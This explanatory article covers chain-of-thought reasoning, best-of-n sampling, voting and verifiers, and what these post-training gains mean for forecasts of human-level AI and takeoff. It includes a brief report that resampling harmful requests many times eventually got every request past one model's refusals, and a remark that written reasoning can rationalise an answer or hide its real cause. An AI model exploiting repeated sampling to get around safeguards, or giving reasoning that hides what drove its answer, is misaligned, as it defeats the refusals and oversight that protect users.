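# Step-by-step reasoning and best-of-n sampling: how gains made after training affect forecasts of human-level AI

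## What can be improved after a model is trained, and why forecasters care

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training one is slow and expensive, and afterwards the numbers inside the model stay the same unless someone trains it further. But a person may still get better results from the same model by asking it to write out its reasoning before it answers, or by collecting many answers and keeping the best. Researchers call these techniques post-training enhancements. They complicate predictions of when AI will match people at most tasks, because forecasters often make these predictions by tracking the size of training runs.

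In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier analysts had measured how quickly developers were adding computation, data and better algorithms to the main training run, but had paid little attention to improvements made afterwards. The paper sorts these improvements into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a web browser or a calculator. Prompting changes the text given to the model, for instance by adding a solved example. Scaffolding is software that divides a job among several copies of the model and passes information between them. Solution choice means generating several candidate answers and picking one. Data enhancements produce better material for further training. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and best-of-n sampling (drawing n answers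 and submitting the one that a scoring rule ranks highest) is a form of solution choice.

According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes improvements as coming increasingly from work done after the main training run.

### Tokens, training and use

Language models process text as tokens, which can be common words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words from web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Their models used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while those in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, use about 128,000.

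To answer a question, the software converts it into tokens and runs them through the model's network, a very long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are the numbers it multiplies by. Each run through the network, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

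A model picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and asking more than once can be useful. Each new token also becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use intermediate results it has already written down.

Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computation. The network processes an enormous body of text and assigns probabilities to each possible next token, and a training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

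Post-training is any training after pretraining. At this stage, Meta's engineers used several rounds of human feedback to make the model follow instructions, and added skills such as tool use. Developers also use reinforcement learning in post-training, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely.

Running a trained model takes computation, called inference compute, and spending more of it on each task to try to get a better result is called inference scaling. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord distinguishes computation used to train a model to reason more effectively from computation that lets it reason for longer when it is used. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a model may need the training before it can make good use of the extra length. DeepSeek, for example, trained its models to work in three modes, with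 different penalties on length during reinforcement learning. In tests on reasoning and knowledge questions, it allowed 8,000 tokens of context in the fastest mode, 128,000 in the middle one and 384,000 in the slowest.

### Counting the computation

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb cover most purposes:

- Training costs about 6 operations per parameter per token.
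- Generating text costs about 2 operations per parameter per token.

The 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in for each token during a forward pass, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The appendix to *CWM* (2025) explains that this takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because the program has to compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations per parameter per token, which brings the total for training to about six.

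For Llama 3 the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is the figure Meta reports. (Meta may well have used the same rule, so the match confirms the arithmetic more than it confirms the rule.)

Many recent models activate only part of the network for each token, an arrangement that engineers call a mixture of experts. For these, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, counts only the active part. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them for any one token, and its developers pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Compare that run with a single answer of 100,000 tokens, which at 1.4 tokens per word is some 70,000 words, the length of a novel:

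- Pre-training: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.
- One long answer: 2 × 49 billion × 100,000 ≈ 9.8 × 10¹⁵ operations.

The training run uses about a billion times as much compute as the answer. This ratio is three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens in the answer, so it doesn't depend on the size of the model. Even a hundred answers of that length would use only about one ten-millionth of the pre-training compute.

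Once a model is trained, the amount of computation it uses per token is nearly fixed. Anyone who wants the same model to put more computation into a problem therefore has to have it generate more tokens, through either longer reasoning or more attempts.

For very long answers, the rule of 2 gives too low an estimate. At each step the model also relates the current token to all the earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting heart recordings with language models, gives the standard formula. With a short question, attention adds roughly 4 × layers × width × n²/2 operations to an answer of n tokens, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. DeepSeek's larger model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. With ordinary attention, a model of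 that size would need about 9 × 10¹⁵ extra operations for the 100,000-token answer, nearly doubling the total. DeepSeek uses a compressed form of attention to avoid much of this. The extra computation is too small to affect a comparison in which one side is a billion times the other, but it matters when choosing between one very long answer and ten short ones.

A single answer takes little compute, but developers serve a great many of them. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses an old figure from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of 100 billion tokens generated per day, or about 36 trillion a year. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion, so a year of use and a training run took about the same amount. The number of operations is an imperfect guide to financial cost, since memory speed may limit running a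 model more than it limits training.

### What a logarithmic axis shows

Most charts of inference scaling plot a score against computation, with computation on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances on this axis represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts added as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Researchers often call a factor of ten an order of magnitude.

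The table uses invented scores for a model that gains ten points with every tenfold increase in the length of its answers.

| Tokens per answer | Place on an ordinary axis | Place on a logarithmic axis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 mm | 3 cm | 40% |
| 10,000 | 1 cm | 6 cm | 50% |
| 100,000 | 10 cm | 9 cm | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 m | 12 cm | 70% |

On the logarithmic chart these points lie on a straight line, and progress looks steady. On an ordinary chart the same points form a curve that rises steeply near the left edge and is almost flat for most of its width. Going from 40% to 50% takes 9,000 extra tokens, and going from 60% to 70% takes 900,000. The straight line therefore means that the gains continue, but each one takes ten times as many extra tokens as the last. If the line flattens, each tenfold increase in tokens produces a smaller gain than the one before.

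This weakness of inference scaling also appears in training. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used for training, and their fitted exponent of about 0.05 implies that ten times the computation lowers the error by about 11%. The important comparison is between training and inference scaling at a given level of spending.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Charts of the time horizon usually have calendar dates on the horizontal axis and a logarithmic scale on the vertical axis, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

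### When AI matches people, and how fast things move afterwards

Forecasters ask two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is about timelines, or the year in which AI systems will perform most tasks as well as people do. The second is about takeoff, the period of faster progress that may follow once AI does much of the work of AI research. A forecaster can consistently expect human-level AI soon with a slow takeoff, or later with a very fast takeoff.

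"Human-level" is a rough term, because AI is already far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. It helps to ask when a system can first do a particular job as well as a person, and whether it then costs more or less than the person's wages.

Post-training enhancements affect timelines and takeoff differently, possibly in opposite directions. Ord explains why in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). On earlier trends, one might have expected the first human-level systems to be much cheaper than human labour. Their owners could have put them to work at once and spent the large profits on chips to run more copies. If the first such systems instead need a great deal of inference compute to reach that level, each further tenfold increase in compute may raise their running cost by up to a factor of ten, and for a while they could cost more than the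 people they match. Human-level AI would then arrive earlier than it otherwise would have, but change less when it arrived.

The supply of chips supports the same conclusion. If we assume that DeepSeek's pre-training run took 100 days, the same chips, working at the same efficiency, could produce about ten million 100,000-token answers a day. That would be enough for a hundred attempts at each of 100,000 tasks.

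But a developer can also use inference compute inside the laboratory. It can run a model at great expense, train a new model to imitate the improved results, and repeat the process with that model. Ord thinks this might lead to explosive growth in capabilities. Whether enhancements slow or hasten takeoff may depend on whether developers spend more of their inference compute in the laboratory or on deployed models.

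### The argument in five steps

The case for thinking that these techniques should change forecasts runs as follows:

1. Reasoning in steps and repeated sampling raise performance without new pre-training.
2. The gains are large beside those from more training.
3. They keep growing instead of running out.
4. They are cheap enough to use widely.
5. They therefore bring human-level AI nearer, and may speed up what follows.

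Step 5 is the conclusion, and it depends on all the other steps. Someone could accept that the techniques work but deny that they make much difference, or agree that they have been important but think that few further gains remain.

Measuring how large the gains are requires a common unit. Davidson and colleagues propose the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as an enhancement does. This unit has a limitation that matters for step 2. More training tends to help with all kinds of tasks, whereas many enhancements help with only one kind, so a gain equivalent to five times the training compute on a mathematics test may not be worth that much overall. A forecast about most human tasks needs gains that are broad as well as large. Ord expects inference scaling to help most where someone can check the solution objectively,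 as in parts of mathematics and programming, but much other work can't be checked that way.

Steps 3 and 4 are in tension. If every further gain takes ten times the computation, performance can keep rising for as long as somebody is willing to pay, but it will not stay cheap. Both steps can hold only within some range of budgets, so it matters a great deal whether human-level performance falls within that range. New techniques could also widen the range by getting more out of the same number of tokens. Whether a gain is cheap also depends on its purpose. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the one-time cost of preparing a model for an enhancement from the extra cost of each later use. A laboratory that wants to demonstrate an ability once can ignore the cost of later use, but a firm that wants to replace a department has to take it into account.

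Whether step 5 follows depends on what the forecaster had already counted, which the list leaves out. The Forethought essay, citing Epoch AI, reports that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. At that rate, an enhancement worth five times the training compute would be worth a year of scaling, and a forecaster who extrapolates from training compute alone would have missed it. A forecaster who extrapolates from the measured performance of released systems would count the gains twice by adding them, because those systems already reason in steps and their past improvement includes whatever the techniques contributed. That forecaster should move the date only if future enhancements improve performance faster than past ones did.

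## Step-by-step reasoning: why writing out the steps helps

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Writing these steps changes the computation that leads to the answer because of the way the network processes text.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers. Each layer takes the results of the layer below, mixes in information from earlier parts of the text and passes new results up. The layers therefore have to run in order, although a chip can do an enormous number of operations at once within each layer. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 61 layers, so it can carry out about 61 consecutive stages of work before it must produce a token. It gets the same number of stages whether it is producing the last word of a familiar proverb or the answer to a long sum.

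Writing out the steps gets around this limit because the model feeds each new token into its bottom layer on the next forward pass. A result that took all 61 layers to compute can then be the starting point for another 61. The model can also use what its layers computed for earlier tokens, but each layer draws only on results from the layer below it, so only the written token can carry a result back to the bottom layer.

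### A puzzle with and without steps

Put five letters in a row, A B C D E, and make six swaps. Which letter ends up in third place?

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap places 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| Swap places 3 and 5 | C E B D A |
| Swap places 1 and 4 | D E B C A |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | D B E C A |
| Swap places 1 and 5 | A B E C D |

Each line is easy for a model that writes out the right-hand column, because the model needs only the row above and one instruction. The whole solution takes about 30 extra tokens, and the model can then read the answer, E, from what it has written.

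A model that must name the letter straight away has to process all six swaps in one forward pass. Six is few enough that a deep network could manage it in principle, and it wouldn't need to go through them in order. It could merge each pair of swaps into a single rearrangement, all at the same time, and then merge the results, which takes three rounds in total. But every doubling of the list adds another round, so a long enough list will need more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can do in one pass. A model that writes out the rows can handle a longer list by writing more of them.

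### What the theory proves

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns this intuition into theorems by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are arrangements of simple AND, OR and NOT gates. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers, which rounds its numbers to a fixed precision, answers at once, it can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. If it first writes T intermediate tokens, it can carry out any computation that a circuit of T gates can. Roughly, each token can record the output of one gate, and later tokens can build on it.

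Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. One was modular addition, which a shallow network can do in parallel. The other three were combining rearrangements (a general version of the letter puzzle), squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a circuit. Researchers conjecture that these three need many consecutive steps. The transformers needed many layers to do them without a chain of thought, or failed altogether, but succeeded with a chain of thought once their depth passed a small threshold.

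In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how many steps a problem needs by letting the number of steps grow at different rates with the input length, n.

| Steps written | What a transformer can then do |
|---|---|
| None | Problems that suit parallel computation; it cannot follow every finite-state machine |
| About log n | Little more; Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where this helps |
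| About n | Follow any finite-state machine |
| About n² | Tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine is a device with a limited number of states that moves between them as it reads its input. The letter puzzle is a finite-state machine whose states are the 120 possible arrangements. Each instruction moves it from one arrangement to another, so a chain about as long as the list of instructions is enough. More generally, t written steps can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine can also reproduce the transformer's work in roughly t² + n² steps, which limits what t written steps can achieve.

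The theorems describe what a transformer could do with ideal parameters, which training may never find. Several of the limits also depend on widely believed but unproven conjectures about complexity. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention in their constructions, and they add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. The theory does establish that the length of a chain of thought is a computational resource, comparable to running time on an ordinary computer, but it does not estimate how well a real model will use that resource.

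### The experiments of 2022

Researchers began prompting models to write out their steps before there was a theory of why it helps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved examples before each arithmetic question. The ordinary prompt gave only the question and answer for each example, while the new prompt also showed the working. The researchers did no further training, so any difference in results came from the prompt.

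Their best-known results are on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems that take several steps to solve. The table gives the percentage that models from two families, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, got right. (The sizes of the GPT-3 models are the researchers' presumption.)

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
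| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Writing out the steps made the small models perform worse, and Wei and colleagues found that these models produced fluent but illogical chains of reasoning. The large models improved greatly, and the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with written steps beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without them. With written steps, the largest PaLM also slightly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that researchers had trained specially for such problems and paired with a program to check its answers. On problems that need only one operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without written steps.

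Wei and colleagues tested whether extra tokens help simply by giving the model more computation. They had models write a row of dots in place of the working. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5% with ordinary examples, 14.3% with examples that included working, and 6.4% with dots. The mechanism described above accounts for this, since dots add forward passes but carry no results from one pass to the next. When the working came after the answer, LaMDA scored 6.1%, which counts against the idea that the examples help only by activating relevant knowledge in the model.

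A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the solved examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then sent everything back with a second prompt that asked for the final answer. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Prompts with eight worked examples still did better, at 48.7% and 93.0%.

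Not all of the gains that Kojima and colleagues reported came from the reasoning itself. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the added sentence raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%. But when they changed only the words that asked for the answer, the model scored 53.8% without any reasoning, so much of the original gap came from how they had worded the question. The same change raised the GSM8K baseline only from 10.4% to 12.5%, so wording explains little of the improvement there.

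These results matter for forecasting because both teams got them from models that already existed. Anyone who had judged text-davinci-002 by its 10% on GSM8K would have badly underestimated it. Wei and colleagues likewise concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

### From a prompt to a setting

Users no longer need to ask for the steps. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to write long chains of thought, in which they try out approaches and correct their own mistakes. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, describes reasoning models as a standard part of new releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, has three sizes, each with about five or six settings for reasoning effort.

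Higher effort settings produce better answers but use more tokens. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, reports that OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max" and Anthropic's from "low" to "max", and that OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as it does for any other output. It also reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a smaller relative of the models discussed earlier, averaged 67.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks at an effort setting of 25 and 76.3% at 100, where it used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, its typical answer grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400.

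If that trend continued, ten times the tokens would add about 23 points, more than twice the ten points in the previous section's invented example. But two settings can't establish a trend, and from a starting point of 67.1% it could last for only one tenfold increase, because a second would take the score above 100%.

A long chain of thought is also weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, even when it improves the model's score. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that the text can rationalise an answer or leave out what caused it.

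### Where steps add little

The early successes were mostly in arithmetic and logic puzzles. To find out how far the benefit extends, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences. They found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, with 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic reasoning, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without one. Even that small difference overstates the method's benefit, because the direct answers used less computation.

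They then ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 sets of questions, and found the same pattern. On MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Writing out the steps helped little or not at all on questions about common sense or reading comprehension.

This is roughly what the serial-computation account would predict. One of the common-sense questions asks where on a river you could fill an upright cup on a sunny day. Anyone who knows about waterfalls can answer immediately. Without that knowledge, writing out the steps helps little, because there are no intermediate results to store. Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that the steps helped mainly with carrying it out. A model did better still when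 it wrote a formal plan and passed it to a conventional solver. So ordinary software can also provide some of the benefit of a chain of thought.

This division has exceptions. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, writing out the steps raised the largest PaLM model's score from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several everyday facts, and from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether sentences about sport were plausible. On a simpler common-sense test, its score rose by less than two percentage points, and the largest GPT-3 model's score fell by six.

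A more serious reservation about using these findings today is that Sprague and colleagues studied models that were prompted to reason. They called for methods beyond prompting, including more training for reasoning, and models with such training may have wider gains. The evidence for that is mixed at best. *Exstill* cites 2025 work by Qian and colleagues in which models trained to reason on general tasks got worse at financial problems. The first step in the argument about human-level AI is secure for tasks with a long sequence of checkable operations, including much of mathematics and programming, but much less secure for "most tasks".

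### When more reasoning lowers the score

A longer chain of reasoning can also give worse answers than a shorter one. Researchers call it inverse scaling when accuracy falls as some resource increases. They first studied it in larger models, which sometimes used their extra capacity in counterproductive ways, for example to imitate undesirable patterns or rely on misleading clues. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea to reasoning length, with tasks on which models do worse as they use more inference compute.

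Those tasks were built to produce the effect, so they show that it exists but not how common it is in ordinary use. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found related patterns in less specialised mathematics and logic problems, where performance fell, or rose and then fell, as chains grew longer. This suggests that each problem has a best chain length. With too few steps, a model has to do too much in each one, while too many give it more chances to make a mistake or abandon a correct answer.

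Training may make reasoning chains longer than is best. *When2Think* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning often rewards a correct final answer without penalizing token use, which encourages longer chains on every kind of question. Effort settings give users some control over length, but the highest setting is not necessarily the most accurate for a given task.

### Longer problems and larger models

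In their own experiments, from September 2026, Laber and colleagues tested how five models handle problems of increasing length. The models came from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family and had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by training smaller existing models to imitate its large reasoning model, R1. The four tasks were adding up a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given place in a list. A simple procedure solves each task, and the researchers could make any of them harder just by lengthening the input. They used inputs of 2 to 500 items, with 100 problems at each length, and cut off any answer that reached 75,000 tokens.

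The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem. They fitted a curve of the form

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

where n is the number of items, p₀ is the success rate at the easy end, p∞ is the floor that it approaches on very long inputs, and ν measures how far the model gets before its performance decays. Each additional ν items reduces the height above the floor to about 37% of what it was. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest.

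A model that makes independent mistakes at a constant rate would produce this kind of curve. If this explanation is right, the smallest model makes a mistake on nearly 4% of the numbers it adds and the largest on about 0.3%. Other causes could produce the same shape, but the explanation fits an older finding by Wei and colleagues, who examined 50 wrong answers from LaMDA and judged 46% of the chains to be almost correct, apart from a slip such as a calculator error or a single missing step. Writing out the steps lets a model attempt a longer computation, but each added step is another chance to make a mistake.

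The shape of the curve matters when measuring AI by the length of task it can complete. If the success rate starts near 100% and decays exponentially towards zero as tasks get longer, the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds half the time on impressively long tasks can therefore still be unreliable on much shorter ones.

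Larger models could manage longer problems, but with diminishing returns. On the addition task, ν grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, with a 95% credible interval of 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplied the length of list a model could manage by about 1.6. The estimated exponent was between zero and one across all the tasks and sampling settings.

The length of correct answers grew as a power of the size of the problem. For finding an item in a list, doubling the length of the input made the answer 43% to 48% longer. Surprisingly, on most tasks the researchers found no clear relation between a model's size and the number of tokens it needed for a correct answer, and where they found one it was weak. Each token requires computation in proportion to the number of parameters, so the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 47 times as much computation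 as the smallest one to produce an answer of the same length.

Laber and colleagues suggest two reasons. Even a better model can't avoid an algorithm's minimum number of operations, and current training doesn't explicitly reward brevity. They acknowledge that they studied one family of models on four artificial tasks, and that DeepSeek built the family on different base models with different tokenizers, which could confound comparisons between sizes.

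*When2Think* reports the opposite pattern for another model family, Olmo-3. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model tended to use more tokens than the 32-billion-parameter one, even though it was much less accurate, and the R1-distilled models showed a similar tendency. The two findings may be compatible, because Laber and colleagues counted tokens only in correct answers. If small models write long answers mostly on problems they get wrong, that measure would miss it.

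Factors other than size also affect how many tokens a model needs. *Exstill* cites Anthropic's comparison of two of its models on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark. At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.5 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score with 76% fewer output tokens. Opus may cost more per token than Sonnet, so the saving in money could be less than 76%.

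## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A model can use extra tokens to make several attempts at a question instead of writing one longer chain of thought. Best-of-n sampling succeeds only if at least one of the n answers is correct and the scoring rule picks a correct one. Extra samples help much more with generating a correct answer than with recognising it.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model produces at least one correct answer separately from how often a selection method chooses a correct one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, made 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. At least one attempt was correct on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts per problem, and on 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers also tried three common ways of choosing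 a final answer. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement from any of them was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

### Why coverage keeps rising but slows down

Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage on a benchmark averages the chance of at least one success over all the problems:

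coverage(k) = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, so Brown and colleagues estimated coverage from samples. They drew N attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the fraction of possible groups of k attempts that include at least one correct attempt. That fraction is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

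On a single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, each further attempt removes a tenth of the remaining chance of failure, so ten attempts find a correct answer 65% of the time and fifty find one 99.5% of the time. Across a whole benchmark, coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rises far more slowly. Brown and colleagues often found that it rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

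Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, took the earlier team's samples from Pythia, a family of small open models, and plotted each of the 128 MATH problems separately. As the number of samples k grew, failure fell exponentially on each problem, but average failure fell only as a power of k. The two patterns differ because a benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty. The model soon solves the easy ones, so the remaining failures come increasingly from problems it almost never gets right.

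Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) as p approaches zero, the average failure rate after k attempts eventually shrinks as k^(−b). Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law in the average failure rate implies a build-up of nearly impossible problems.

The beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, has this shape near zero, with the exponent b as its first parameter. The table uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.7, which gives an average success rate of 30% on a single attempt. For comparison, the middle column assumes that every problem has a success rate of exactly 30%.

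| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, equal difficulty | Unsolved, beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 38% |
| 100 | practically none | 19% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 9.7% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 4.9% |

After k attempts, most of the remaining failures come from problems with a success rate below about 1/k. In this distribution, about 22% of problems have a success rate below 1 in 100, and about 11% have one below 1 in 1,000. Making ten times as many attempts therefore cuts failures by a factor of about 10^0.3, or roughly half.

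A real model comes close to this example. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) found that samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. Combined with the paper's measure of how much difficulty varied between problems, this implies a first parameter of about 0.29. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the model's coverage after ten attempts was 61%, against 62% in the table, and that it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. After 10,000 attempts, two problems remained unsolved, compared with about six in the table.

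Coverage doesn't always follow a power law. When researchers repeatedly tried to get models to comply with harmful requests, every request eventually worked on one model, Llama 3 8B. There was no cluster of nearly impossible requests, and failures fell faster than any power law. By contrast, if a model has no chance of solving some problems, coverage stays below 100% however many attempts it makes. Brown and colleagues found that every Pythia model scored zero on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts. They suspect the models had seen too little code in training.

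This explanation can be used to predict coverage at large budgets. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculated the coverage curve from it, instead of extending the curve itself. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold.

Weak models gain most from extra attempts. On MATH, coverage for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of that gain may be luck, since a correct final number counts even if the reasoning was invalid. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought behind Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to GSM8K's grade-school word problems and judged over 90% of them valid. They didn't check the tiny models' reasoning, where lucky guesses seem more likely.

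Coverage therefore supports the claim that gains keep growing, but at an exponent of 0.3, each halving of the failures requires ten times as much sampling as the last. Users benefit from coverage only if they can tell which answer is correct.

### Letting the answers vote

The simplest way to choose is to submit the answer that appears most often. Wang and colleagues popularised this method in 2022 under the name self-consistency. The model writes several chains of thought, and the system counts only the final answers. This works when correct solutions agree and incorrect ones give many different answers. Bay and Yearick report that voting raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 77% on a single attempt to 87%, and the 70-billion-parameter version's score from 93% to 97%.

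Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and many different wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote among 100 attempts is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never is, even though the correct answer is nearly certain to be among them. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which is wrong in this case.

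On a whole benchmark, voting accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured this with 256 attempts by a one-billion-parameter Llama model at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Single attempts were right about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88%, but voting levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts. The correct answer can win without a majority. It had a majority on only 20% of the problems. On most of the others where voting succeeded, the wrong answers were scattered enough for the correct one to come first with less than half the votes.

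Voting also works only when software can tell whether two answers match. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, but two good essays or two working programs are rarely identical.

### Scoring answers with a trained model

A trained verifier can pick out a correct answer even if it appears only once. Cobbe and colleagues introduced best-of-n with such a verifier in 2021. Developers label a model's solutions as right or wrong and train a second model, the verifier, to predict the labels. The verifier then scores n new solutions, and the system submits the one with the highest score. A system of this kind set the GSM8K record that the largest PaLM model narrowly beat.

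A verifier that learns only from final answers gets little information about where a solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a verifier on labels for individual steps. Such a verifier scores a solution step by step, so it can mark down an early mistake even if the final answer looks plausible. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, write that stronger verifiers, including those trained on steps, have sometimes added tens of percentage points over a single sample.

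Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) say in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* that step-level verifiers are expensive and work only in narrow fields. These verifiers also tend to be overconfident about long solutions unlike those they were trained on.

Two of the three selection methods that Brown and colleagues tried used a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people would prefer. One submitted the answer with the highest score, and the other took a vote among the answers, weighting each vote by its score. Both stopped improving at around 100 samples. Most of the correct GSM8K answers that the researchers read were reached by valid reasoning, which a better verifier could have used to identify them.

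How well a verifier works also depends on the subject. Iyengar tested a score that combines several weak verifiers. Choosing the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, depending on the number of samples, but only about 43% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On GPQA, asking a randomly chosen language model to judge each answer once gave higher accuracy, 46% to 49%.

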